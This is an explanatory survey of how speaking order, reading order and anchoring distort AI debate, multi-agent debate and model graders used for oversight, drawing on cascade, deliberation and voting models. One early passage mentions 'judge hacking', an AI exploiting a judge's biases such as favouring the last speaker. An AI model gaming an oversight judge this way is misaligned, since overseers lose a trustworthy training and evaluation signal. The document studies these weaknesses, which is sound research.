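# Order effects and anchoring in AI debate and multi-model oversight

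## What order effects and anchoring are, and where they enter AI oversight

An order effect is a change in the outcome of a discussion or judgement caused only by the order in which the same participants speak or the same material appears. Anchoring occurs when an initial answer or number influences later judgements more than its value as evidence warrants. Researchers have long studied both in human judgement. They matter for AI oversight because several oversight schemes have models argue before a judge, discuss a question in a group, or grade one another's answers, and in each case some argument, opinion or answer has to come first.

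*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) follows three language models through one such discussion. The question asked how engineers use standard tables to select the dimensions of a key, the small metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. The correct answer, out of ten options, is the diameter of the shaft. Two of the models were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the third was a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When answering alone, Flash-Lite chooses the thickness of the key and Flash chooses the shaft diameter. In the discussion, the two copies spoke first and chose thickness. The stronger model then chose thickness too, and never brought up the answer it gives alone. All three stayed with thickness for four rounds, so the majority answer was wrong.

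If the stronger model spoke first, the same three models under the same voting rule could reach the opposite verdict. Xu and colleagues did not trace that run, so this is an illustration. With no earlier answers to react to, the stronger model would presumably give its own answer, which was correct. The copies might well follow it. In another run, the stronger model still spoke third, but a prompt told it to resist changing its answer. It held to the shaft diameter, and both copies switched in the next round.

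### Why anyone wants models to supervise models

Developers train models partly on human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they preferred. This requires people who can tell good output from bad. For some tasks, they can do this even if they couldn't do the task themselves. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. But people may not be able to judge a long proof or a large body of code.

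Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the term, making a limited amount of human supervision go far enough and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A common proposal is to have AI help the supervisor. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, starts from the idea that a second, equally superhuman system could point out flaws in the first one's work.

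The verdicts of such a scheme are meant to serve as a training signal, so even small distortions matter. Rewarding a model for persuading a judge gives it an incentive to learn whatever persuades that judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for an AI system exploiting the judge's prior beliefs and biases. A bias towards whoever spoke last would be easy to exploit. There may also be little room for such distortions, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which every protocol's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

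Most of this is still laboratory work. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Three arrangements

In judged debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, human or model, picks one. The idea of using debate for AI safety goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. In that version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge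 doesn't need to know any of this beforehand and only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left that claim to be tested by experiment, and ran a small first one with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing six pixels in all to a judge that could not see the picture. The debate reached the right answer for 88.9% of pictures, compared with 59.4% when the judge saw six random pixels. Irving and colleagues also noted that the rules favoured the player who moved second. Later experiments often assign each debater a side. For example, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had strong language models argue for opposite answers to weaker ones acting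 as judges.

In multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and revise them over multiple rounds. The answers are then combined, usually by majority vote. The discussion about the key was a debate of this type among three models. The first model answers from the question alone, the second also sees the first one's answer and reasoning, and the third sees the answers and reasoning of both. On every later turn, a model reads the discussion so far and is prompted to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer. After four rounds (twelve contributions), the majority of the last answers becomes the group's answer. These turns are sequential, meaning that each model sees what others said earlier in the round. With simultaneous turns, all the models answer at once and see what the others wrote only afterward.

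Sequential and simultaneous designs are both common in multi-agent debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs and classed 42.4% as sequential, 47.0% as simultaneous and 8.0% as a mixture. It also found that researchers seldom control or report the speaking order in sequential designs. Multi-agent debate usually aims to produce better answers and doesn't involve a weaker supervisor. It becomes a form of oversight when the group's task is to assess somebody else's output.

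In the simplest arrangement, one model grades answers that others have already written. It reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to rank models and to supply reward in training. A grader can also score answers one at a time, each in its own prompt.

### Three routes by which order acts

Order can influence a verdict in three ways. The order in which a judge reads finished texts can sway the verdict even though the texts stay the same. Speaking order changes the texts themselves, because later speakers respond to what came before. An early answer or vote can have an effect even without an argument. Seeing "two in favour so far" may be enough to move someone who has not yet committed.

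| Arrangement | Reading order | Speaking order | Early answers on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged debate | Present: the judge reads one side before the other | Present with sequential turns; absent within a simultaneous round | Debaters know each other's opening answers; a judge sees earlier verdicts only if several judges vote in the open |
| Multi-agent debate | Present: each model reads the others' answers as a list | Present with sequential turns; absent within a simultaneous round | Present from the second speaker on, or from the second round if turns are simultaneous |
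| One model grading others | Present when the grader compares answers in one prompt | Absent: the authors finished before the grading began | Present only if the prompt contains an earlier grade or a suggested score |

Simultaneous turns therefore don't remove all order effects. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had all the models write at the same time and varied only where the correct answers appeared in the list that each model then received. Groups did best when the correct answers came last. Xu and colleagues used sequential turns and found that the first speaker had the advantage. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the position of finished answers in a list, while the second concerns how an answer influences everything written after it.

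The distinction also limits what a swap test can reveal. A swap test repeats a comparison with the order reversed to see whether the verdict changes. This works well when a grader compares two finished answers, because the texts can simply be exchanged. Reversing a debate transcript puts rebuttals before the points they rebut, which makes little sense. Even if the judge could follow it, the debaters would have produced a different transcript had the other side opened. To test speaking order, an experimenter has to run the whole discussion again.

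### The terms, on one example

Suppose several engineers must decide whether a bridge can stay open and estimate the cost of repairs. Each has run a test whose results the others have not seen. Those results are her private signal, the evidence a participant has before hearing from anyone else.

The first engineer reads a report for closing the bridge and then a report for keeping it open. Giving the first report more weight because she read it first is primacy, and giving the second more weight because she read it last is recency. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the text, and it can favour earlier or later answers. An engineer strongly biased towards the second position would vote to keep the bridge open, but would vote to close it if the reports were swapped. Some models behave similarly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared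 pairs of summaries in both orders. Among the 908 pairs counted as showing an order effect, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one.

Anchoring requires a starting value. Before estimating the repair cost, the second engineer notices a figure of two million on a form left over from a different bridge, and her estimate ends up closer to two million than it otherwise would have.

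Conformity means changing an answer towards the one others have given, whether or not their answer is good evidence. Suppose an engineer privately thinks a bridge is sound, but hears two colleagues say "close it" and says the same. This is conformity whether she deferred to their seniority or drew a sensible conclusion from two tests that disagree with hers.

If the reason was the second, an information cascade may be under way. The first two engineers reported their own test results. The third weighed those two results against her own and followed them. A fourth, whose test also shows a sound bridge, can work out that the third would have said "close it" whatever her test showed, so the fourth faces the same two results and does the same. Each later engineer also does best to copy, so the group learns nothing from their tests. Even a dozen more tests showing a sound bridge would not change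 the group's answer, although nobody has reasoned badly.

Research on anchoring, by contrast, began by studying plain mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described how people estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically too little. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

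Another of their demonstrations is also an order effect. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for one group, which saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and 512 for another, which saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward too little, which would explain why the group that saw the large numbers first gave higher estimates.

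### Influence, bias and accuracy

The subjects had watched the wheel spin, so they could learn nothing about Africa from its number, and any influence it had on their estimates was an error. An earlier speaker's answer, by contrast, usually does carry evidence. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the weaker models working alone got 41.3% of the questions right on average, well above chance with four to ten options per question, and the stronger ones got 62.3%. A listener should therefore give such an answer some weight, though two copies of one model probably share many mistakes and deserve less weight than two independent opinions would. Listening also seems to have helped, since even in the less favourable order the groups scored higher than the stronger model did alone.

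An early speaker can sway the others without any of them being biased. Proving bias would require knowing how reliable the early speaker is and showing that the listeners moved further than that reliability warrants. A change in the outcome when the order changes does not prove bias either, because a cascade can cause one even when every participant reasons correctly. It does show that the outcome depends on something besides the evidence the group started with, which is a defect in an oversight procedure whatever the cause.

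Experimenters can measure whether a judge's answer changes with the order of the texts, whether the changes favor one position, and how well the judge's overall ranking agrees with the human one. These measures do not always move together in practice. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses two figures for model judges. The first is consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the texts are swapped. The second is the share of inconsistent pairs in which the judge picked the text shown first, where one half means the flips favor neither position. Most of the flips came from pairs of nearly equal rank, where a wrong choice matters least, and neither figure tracked agreement with the human ranking.

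Xu and colleagues measure the stronger model's influence separately. They use only the questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagree when each answers alone and the group ends up with one of those two answers, which is around 45% of questions. The stronger model's influence is the share of these on which the group chooses its answer.

Accuracy can change much less than influence does. When the stronger model spoke first instead of last, its influence rose from 58.8% to 79.8%, while the group's accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 68.8%. The 21-point rise in influence applied to 45% of the questions, so the group switched to the stronger model's answer on roughly nine questions in a hundred. The weaker model had been right on some of those, and both models were wrong on others, so the net gain was a little over two correct answers per hundred questions.

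Kenton and colleagues found that showing a judge the two answers in both orders made little difference to its accuracy. Accuracy changed much more in *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), where reversing a chain of three small models raised their score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 75%. But the last model in that chain has the most influence on the final decision, and the reversal replaced the smallest model in that position with a more capable one. Some of the 19-point gain may therefore come from that replacement rather than from anchoring.

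## Models of why early speakers sway even rational groups

A group's answer can depend on its speaking order even when every member reasons correctly. Banerjee (1992) showed how with a model of herd behaviour, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) with a model of information cascades. In both models, people choose in turn, and each has some private evidence and can see the earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of kidney patients who turn down a good donor organ because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Perhaps only the first few patients refused the kidney on its merits, but a long list of refusals looks like strong evidence against it.

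### How a cascade starts

Suppose the bridge engineers must say whether the bridge is sound, and before any tests it is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each engineer runs one test. The tests are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The engineers then announce their verdicts in turn. Each knows how accurate the tests are and hears the earlier verdicts, but not the test results behind them. Each wants her own verdict to be right, and if her evidence is evenly balanced, she goes with her own test.

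The first engineer has only her own test, so anyone who hears her verdict knows her result. If the second engineer's test agrees, she announces the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and she goes with her own, so her verdict also reveals her result.

If these two verdicts match, they outweigh any single test, and the cascade described earlier begins with the third engineer. If they differ, they cancel out, and the third engineer is in the same position as the first. In general, once one verdict leads the other by two, every later engineer copies it.

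The first two tests are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They split with probability 0.42, in which case the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten engineers is 0.42 to the fifth power, or about 1.3%. In the long run, 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%, of groups settle on the truth, and the other 15.5% settle permanently on the wrong answer. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives a general formula, which simplifies to p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) for tests of accuracy p. Tests that are right 60% of the time lead about 69% of groups to the truth, and tests that are right 90% of the time lead about 99% there.

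The rule for breaking ties affects how often groups reach the right answer. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, an undecided person tosses a coin. The second engineer then sometimes agrees with the first only because of the toss, so a cascade can start from a single real test result, and the share of groups that end up right drops to about 75%.

### What the group loses

If the engineers instead voted without hearing one another, the group would become more reliable as it grew. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), under which the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. The table compares the two procedures for tests that are right 70% of the time.

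| Engineers | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, votes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 84.5% |

With three engineers, voting in sequence works as well as voting independently, because the third engineer copies only if the first two agree, and by then her vote can't change the majority. With 25 engineers, the majority is wrong in fewer than one case in fifty when they vote independently, but in more than one in seven when they vote in sequence. On average, a cascade begins after about three and a half verdicts, and later engineers' tests no longer affect their verdicts. Even a very long sequence is only slightly more reliable than five engineers voting independently.

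The cascade also produces an order effect in the strict sense. Suppose 17 of the 25 tests came out right and 8 wrong, and only the speaking order varies. An independent majority vote always gives the right answer, but when the group members speak in sequence, about 15% of the possible orders lead to the wrong verdict.

### What breaks a cascade

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. After two verdicts of "sound", everyone is 84.5% confident that the bridge is sound, and a hundred more verdicts do not raise that confidence because everyone knows the later engineers are copying. If someone then publishes a new test result of "unsound", the effective lead for "sound" shrinks from two to one. The next engineer has reason to use her own test again, and the group resumes learning.

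A group can avoid cascades by passing on evidence instead of verdicts. If each engineer gives the next one her test report and all the earlier ones, the last of 25 knows every result and is right 98.3% of the time. In a discussion, giving reasons can also prevent cascades, provided the reasons include what the speaker knew beforehand. Reasons do not help if a speaker adopts the others' answer and then writes a justification for it, as seems to have happened in the discussion about the key.

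It also helps if each engineer states how confident she is that the bridge is sound, instead of giving only a verdict. After two engineers with favourable tests have spoken, a third would say 93% if her test was favourable and 70% if it was not. Listeners can work out her result from the number but not from a verdict, because she would say "sound" either way. This works only if the figures are honest and well calibrated and listeners know how to interpret them.

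A better-informed latecomer can end a cascade, but to overrule a two-vote lead, her evidence must be right more than 84.5% of the time. An engineer whose test is 80% accurate would still copy the lead, and the others would never learn her result. An engineer whose test is 90% accurate would follow her own result, so her verdict counts as evidence for everyone after her, whether or not it agrees with the lead.

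### When listeners move towards each speaker

The cascade depends on coarse answers, but early speakers can also gain an advantage when everyone states an exact number. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's *Anchoring in Deliberations* (2018) models a group that has to agree on a quantity. Each member starts with a private estimate. One member announces hers, and all the others revise theirs before the next one speaks. Listeners move halfway towards her number if they consider her as reliable as themselves, a quarter of the way if they consider her somewhat less reliable, and three quarters if somewhat more. They ignore her if they consider her much less reliable and adopt her number if they consider her much more reliable. Once everyone has spoken, another round begins in the same order.

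Suppose three engineers who regard each other as equals estimate a repair at 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 million, and speak in that order. After the first speaks, the other two each move halfway toward her figure, the second to 1.05 million and the third to 1.4 million. The second then announces 1.05 million, half of which reflects the first engineer's estimate rather than her own, and the third moves again, to 1.225 million. If they continue taking turns, they converge on about 1.1 million. In the opposite order, they would converge on about 1.7 million. The plain average of their original estimates is 1.4 million.

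Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved that in a group of equals, each speaker's initial estimate has half the weight of the previous speaker's. Among three people, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The first speaker always has slightly more than half of the total weight, even in a group of ten, where the last speaker has less than a thousandth. The weights stay in the same order if everyone moves slightly less than halfway.

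It is debatable how rational these people are. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call them boundedly rational and take the halfway rule from the philosophical view that people who disagree with an equal should give both opinions the same weight. But the third engineer heard the first one's estimate and can work out that the second one's figure already includes it. By moving halfway each time, she counts the first estimate twice. She could correct for this with simple arithmetic, because every announcement is an exact number. An engineer in a cascade could not, because the verdicts she hears do not contain the information she would need. The model therefore shows only that a compromise rule that looks fair favours the first speaker, not that full rationality does.

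Early speakers' advantage also depends on people announcing revised opinions. If each of the three engineers announced her original estimate instead, and listeners still moved halfway toward each one, the order effect would switch from primacy to recency. After one round, the average of the three revised estimates would give weights of 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 to the first, second and third speaker, because each new announcement dilutes the earlier ones.

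Hartmann and Rafiee Rad simulated groups whose members differ in reliability and counted how often the consensus lay closest to the first speaker's initial estimate. A reliable member had much more influence when she spoke first than when she spoke in the middle or last. The effect appeared even when the first speaker was less reliable than everyone else (0.6 against 0.9 on a scale from zero to one). In such cases, it shrank but did not vanish when members could judge one another's reliability more finely. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad had looked for established empirical evidence of this effect but found only anecdotes and hints from research on company boards.

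### How speaking first compares with other advantages

Speaking first might matter less than being influential or holding an opinion that many others share. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, compared these three factors in a related model with groups of 3 to 99 people. Each person starts with a random ranking of three options, which may include ties. After each person announces their ranking, the listeners move to a compromise between their own ranking and the speaker's. How far they move depends on the speaker's influence, a number between zero and one that is drawn at random and is the same for all listeners. After a few rounds, majority votes on each pair of options determine the group's ranking.

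The main measure is the distance between a person's initial ranking and the group's final one, as a percentage of the largest possible distance. Speaking first reduced it by 21.7 percentage points on average, and being the most influential member reduced it by only 2.4. In groups of three the most influential member did better than the first speaker, but in groups of seven she did worse.

This comparison somewhat understates the importance of influence. In a group of 51, the most influential person has an expected score of about 0.98 and the runner-up about 0.96, so there is little difference between them. Influence mattered a great deal for the first speaker. A first speaker with the maximum score gained 47 points, while one with a score of zero lost 4. These estimates imply that speaking first helps only people with an influence score above about 0.08.

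The popularity of the first speaker's ranking and the initial similarity of members' rankings mattered less. In these random groups, the share of members who held the first speaker's ranking was usually close to 8%, and a typical variation of about 4 percentage points changed the average member's distance by less than one point. Raising the share from none to all would reduce the distance by 21.2 points. A typical increase in initial similarity changed the distance by about one point. Neither factor changed the first speaker's advantage much. Groups of people chosen for their shared views could differ from these random ones.

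The advantage shrank quickly with position. In groups of 51, speaking first rather than last gave an advantage of 21.7 points, speaking second 10.5, third 4.8 and fourth 1.5, and from fifth place on the order made no difference. This is close to the halving that Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved for groups of equals. Rafiee Rad and colleagues give the same explanation, that only the first opinion announced is uninfluenced by others and every later one has already moved towards it. They expect little benefit from shuffling the order between rounds, because everyone's opinion has moved by the second round.

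The effect depends heavily on how readily people compromise. When nobody gave a speaker's opinion more weight than their own, the advantage fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 on the same measure, still about five times the advantage of being the most influential.

Leyva Galano (2024), in *Anchoring in deliberations of structured groups*, asked whether the result holds only under such rules. He considered a large family of possible discussions, with different probabilities of moving from one set of opinions to the next. The first speaker had the advantage in a clear majority of them, and that majority grew with the number of acceptable opinions. He proved this for discussions with many possible opinions but has only simulations for those with few, so his result is least secure for debates between two fixed answers.

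### Voters who care about the group's verdict

Each engineer in the cascade wants her own verdict to be right. Members of a committee may care more about whether the committee is right, which changes how a rational member should act. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) starts from the observation that such a voter should consider when her vote would change the outcome.

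Suppose five engineers vote in turn on whether a bridge is sound, and the majority decides. The first two have voted "sound", but the third engineer's own test indicates "unsound". In a cascade she would copy them. But if she cares only about the majority's decision, her vote matters only if the other four split evenly, which requires the last two to vote "unsound". Provided the others all follow their own tests, those tests are then split two against two, and hers should decide. So she votes "unsound", even though she thinks the bridge is probably sound. If everyone reasons this way, the group reaches 83.7% accuracy, the same as with a secret ballot.

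Dekel and Piccione proved a general version of this for votes between two options, where voters are alike in their interests and in the quality of their information. If all voters follow the same strategy and use their private information in an equilibrium of the simultaneous vote (a set of strategies from which no voter gains by departing), the same strategies are also an equilibrium under every voting order. When a decision requires unanimity, essentially all equilibria are the same whatever the order, even if the voters differ. A voter then affects the outcome only if everyone else votes yes, so she should vote as though they will, and hearing some of them vote yes first doesn't change her choice.

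The theorem does not rule out herding. Dekel and Piccione cite work by Fey and by Wit, who found a second equilibrium in a simple case. In that equilibrium, voters follow their own evidence until one option is two votes ahead, and everyone after that votes for the leader. Order can therefore still matter among rational voters, though it need not. The theorem also covers only votes that count, not discussion or straw polls.

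In some cases voting in sequence is strictly better than voting simultaneously. Dekel and Piccione describe three voters who decide by majority on a proposal that may be good, slightly harmful or disastrous, where a bad signal proves that it isn't good. The first voter votes no only if she has seen a bad signal, and the other two then follow her whatever they have seen. In a simultaneous vote, a voter who alone had seen a bad signal could not warn the others.

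### Who should speak first

If some members know more than others, a natural rule is to hear the least expert first, so that the others don't intimidate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, trace this rule to the Talmud, under which the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin gave their opinions first in capital cases. They test it in a model where each expert wants to look well informed and an outside decision-maker acts on what the experts say. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong prevailing view would look mistaken if she reported it, so she repeats the prevailing view, and the decision-maker, who knows this, learns nothing from her.

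With two experts and equal starting odds, either order leads to the decision that the full evidence supports. If one view already prevails, hearing the more able expert first can be better. With four experts, hearing the least able first can fail even when the starting odds are equal. In one of the paper's examples, the experts are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time, so their evidence shifts the odds by factors of about 1.67, 1.8, 2.78 and 5. Suppose the three weaker experts have evidence for a project and the most able has evidence against it. The combined evidence then favours the project by 5 to 3.

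If they speak in order of ability, the two weakest bring the odds to 3 to 1 in favour. The 73.5% expert then supports the project whatever her evidence, because a factor of 2.78 cannot outweigh 3, so the decision-maker learns nothing from her support. The ablest expert then speaks against, the odds fall to 3 to 5, and the decision-maker rejects the project. If the ablest speaks third instead, the odds are already 3 to 5 when the 73.5% expert speaks. Her evidence can now change the outcome, so she gives her honest opinion in favour, and the decision-maker approves the project.

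Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that with five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order always leads to the decision that the full evidence supports. Improving one expert's ability can even lead the committee to worse decisions. Simultaneous reports solve the problem if both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Otherwise, open discussion can do better. If the prevailing view is so strong that a junior expert would just repeat it, a senior colleague's dissent may create enough doubt for the junior to speak honestly.

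Dekel and Piccione mention the opposite recommendation, that better-informed voters should vote earlier, for cases where voters care about the group's verdict and there are two options and two possible signals. They doubted that anyone could find general rules. Alpern and Chen (2020), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, studied voting order for jurors who each vote for the verdict they think most likely, with the majority deciding. They proved that with three jurors of different ability, the one of middle ability should vote first, then the most able, then the least able. The most able juror should not vote first because the others may just follow her, or last because the first two may already have decided the verdict.

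| Model | What each speaker wants | Who decides | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottaviani and Sørensen | To look well informed | An outsider who weighs every statement | No general rule; with two experts and equal starting odds, either order works |
| Dekel and Piccione | A correct group verdict | A vote | Order need not matter among equals; better informed first in a special case |
| Alpern and Chen | A correct vote of her own | The majority | Middle, ablest, least able, for three jurors |

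Voting order can have only a small effect on accuracy. Suppose three jurors each have one yes-or-no clue, and the clues are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time. If the most able juror votes first, the others copy her and the verdict is right 70% of the time, compared with 71.9% if she votes second. Alpern and Chen also found that a secret ballot is more reliable than open voting when jurors have similar abilities, but open voting in the best order is more reliable when their abilities differ enough. If jurors reveal their evidence along with their votes, the most able should go first.

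Xu and colleagues' groups of language models scored slightly higher, by 2.4 points, when the stronger model spoke first than when it spoke last. This agrees with Alpern and Chen's proof that having speakers go from most to least able beats the reverse. Their ordering rule would put the stronger model second, between the two weaker ones. But the language models gave reasons and discussed questions with up to ten options over four rounds, so the difference is weak evidence about which theory describes them.

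### Where language models may differ

The cascade model assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely for models that share training data and even less likely for copies of one model. In the extreme case, the first two speakers always give the same answer. If the third speaker treats their answers as independent, a cascade starts every time and is right only 70% of the time, compared with 84.5% when errors really are independent. A rational third speaker who knew about the overlap would count the two answers as one. Shared mistakes would also make a secret ballot less reliable than the table above suggests.

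It also assumes that each speaker knows how reliable the others are and weights their answers correctly. But a model may have little to judge another's answer by except how convincing it sounds. If every engineer copied the leading verdict once it was one vote ahead, the group would just repeat the first speaker and be right 70% of the time. If they all relied on their own judgment until one verdict led by three votes, 92.7% of groups would settle on the truth. So some stubbornness would make a group of overly deferential models more accurate, even though each stubborn member would sometimes be wrong to ignore the others.

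A model's response may depend on more than the vote count, such as where an answer appears in the prompt. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in simulated social networks, no single response curve could describe how a model's decision to share a post depended on its local surroundings.

The models of deliberation assume that listeners revise their opinions after every announcement. A language model in a sequential discussion usually reads all the earlier messages together before answering, including the first speaker's original answer. It could therefore avoid counting that answer twice, but if it simply averages what it reads, the first speaker keeps an advantage. Suppose each of three speakers in the first round gives equal weight to her own estimate and every earlier announcement. The third speaker's answer is then one half the first speaker's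 estimate, one third her own and one sixth the second speaker's.

An AI model's objective is also uncertain. A prompt that asks for its best answer makes it like the engineer who wants to be right herself. To resemble Dekel and Piccione's voters, it would have to choose its vote for the effect on the group's verdict, which requires working out when that vote would change the verdict. A model trained to win approval may act more like Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts and avoid an answer that would look foolish.

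Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, avoid most of these doubts by building the correct reasoning into their agents. Each agent combines a language model with a separate program. The language model reads a text and gives it one of a limited number of labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". The program combines this label with the current public belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Other agents see the action, which changes the public belief.

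They proved that such a sequence of agents ends in a cascade after a finite number of steps with probability one. The basic version assumes that readings are private and actions are public. The theorem also holds if a fixed number of agents after each agent can see its reading, provided they disregard its action, which gives them no further information. A corollary extends the result to chains in which each model passes on a text it has rewritten. The proof does not depend on any tendency of language models to conform. The herding comes from the program and its limited information, so giving a language model perfect reasoning would not prevent cascades.

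Jain and Krishnamurthy illustrate this with agents that used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to decide whether a user was spreading hate speech. The model's readings were right 80% of the time. Agents with readings this accurate use their own evidence only while the public belief is between 20% and 80%, and copy earlier agents once it leaves that range. In the two runs shown, which started from different prior beliefs, both groups ended in a cascade, one of them on the wrong answer.

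## Game models of two-sided debate and the value of the last word

Debaters before a judge want to win and choose what to mention, whereas members of a jury or expert panel may all want the right answer. Irving and colleagues noticed that their game with handwritten digits favoured the player who moved second. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a general model called feature debate, based on that game, and used it to work out how the second player's advantage relates to wrong answers.

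In feature debate, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the pixels in a picture. The true answer to the question depends on the features and is also a number between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature, while the judge knows only how likely each combination of features is. The debaters state their answers at the same time, and a coin toss decides who argues first. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to a fixed number each. Debaters have no reason to lie about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. At the end, the judge calculates the expected answer given everything revealed, ignoring why the debaters chose those features. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from this final belief minus her own distance, so one debater gains what the other loses.

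### A debate with one argument each

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge is sound (1) or unsound (0). Its left and right joints each have a 25% chance of being cracked and, independently, a 20% chance of having been reinforced. The bridge is unsound if either joint is cracked and not reinforced. In fact, both joints are cracked and both are reinforced, so the bridge is sound. Alice argues for a high answer and Bob for a low one, and each may reveal one fact.

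Before hearing anything, the judge thinks each joint is safe with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the bridge with probability 0.64. If Alice goes first, her best move is to reveal that one joint, say the left, is reinforced. This raises the judge's belief that the bridge is safe to 0.8. Bob then reveals that the right joint is cracked, and the belief falls to 0.2, the probability that the right joint was reinforced. It was reinforced, but Alice has no turn left to reveal it.

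If Bob goes first and reveals the crack in the left joint, the judge's belief falls to 0.16. Alice answers that this joint is reinforced, and the belief rises to 0.8. Bob has no turn left to bring up the right joint. Neither debater can do better by opening with a different fact. The judge's final belief therefore depends only on who speaks last, and is 0.2 if Bob does or 0.8 if Alice does.

Now suppose Alice answers 0.8 and Bob answers 0.2. If Alice speaks second, her answer matches the judge's final belief and Bob's is 0.6 away, so she gains 0.6 and he loses 0.6. If Bob speaks second, their payoffs switch.

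Neither debater has a reason to give the true answer, which is 1. Over the two equally likely orders, any answer between 0.2 and 0.8 is on average 0.3 away from the judge's final belief, while the true answer is on average 0.5 away. An honest debater would therefore lose 0.2 on average to an opponent who picked any number in that range.

### What the gap between the two orders measures

Kovařík and Carey proved the general version. Suppose both debaters argue as well as possible. Let L be the judge's final belief when the debater arguing for the higher answer speaks first, and H the final belief when she speaks second. L is never greater than H, because speaking second is never a disadvantage here. If a coin flip decides the order, the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. When both debaters choose answers in that range, the second speaker gains the difference between the two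 answers, which can be as much as H − L.

The same gap limits how accurate the debate can be. Kovařík and Carey rate a debate by the worst answer that can win when both sides play optimally. Since every answer from L to H is optimal and the truth can't be close to both ends, the worst winning answer is at least (H − L)/2 from the truth. The error equals this bound only if the truth is halfway between L and H. In the bridge debate the bound is 0.3, but the error can be 0.8, because Bob can win with an answer of 0.2.

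This suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is to hold the debate in both orders. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. Kovařík and Carey describe an extreme case in which the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects any switch she hasn't seen to be off. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge confidently changes her mind, so L and H can be near opposite ends of the scale.

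The check works in only one direction. Suppose a claim is true only if eleven unlikely conditions all hold, and each debater has ten arguments. The honest debater can establish only ten of the conditions, and her opponent won't mention the eleventh, so the judge rejects a true claim whichever debater speaks first.

Order also makes no difference when arguments are independent pieces of evidence that add up, because each side then uses its strongest ones. But the judge can still be wrong. Suppose the odds start even, five facts each favour side A by 2 to 1, and one fact favours side B by 4 to 1. If each side presents one fact, the judge ends at odds of 2 to 4 for A, or 33%, whoever goes first. All six facts together would give A odds of 32 to 4, or 89%.

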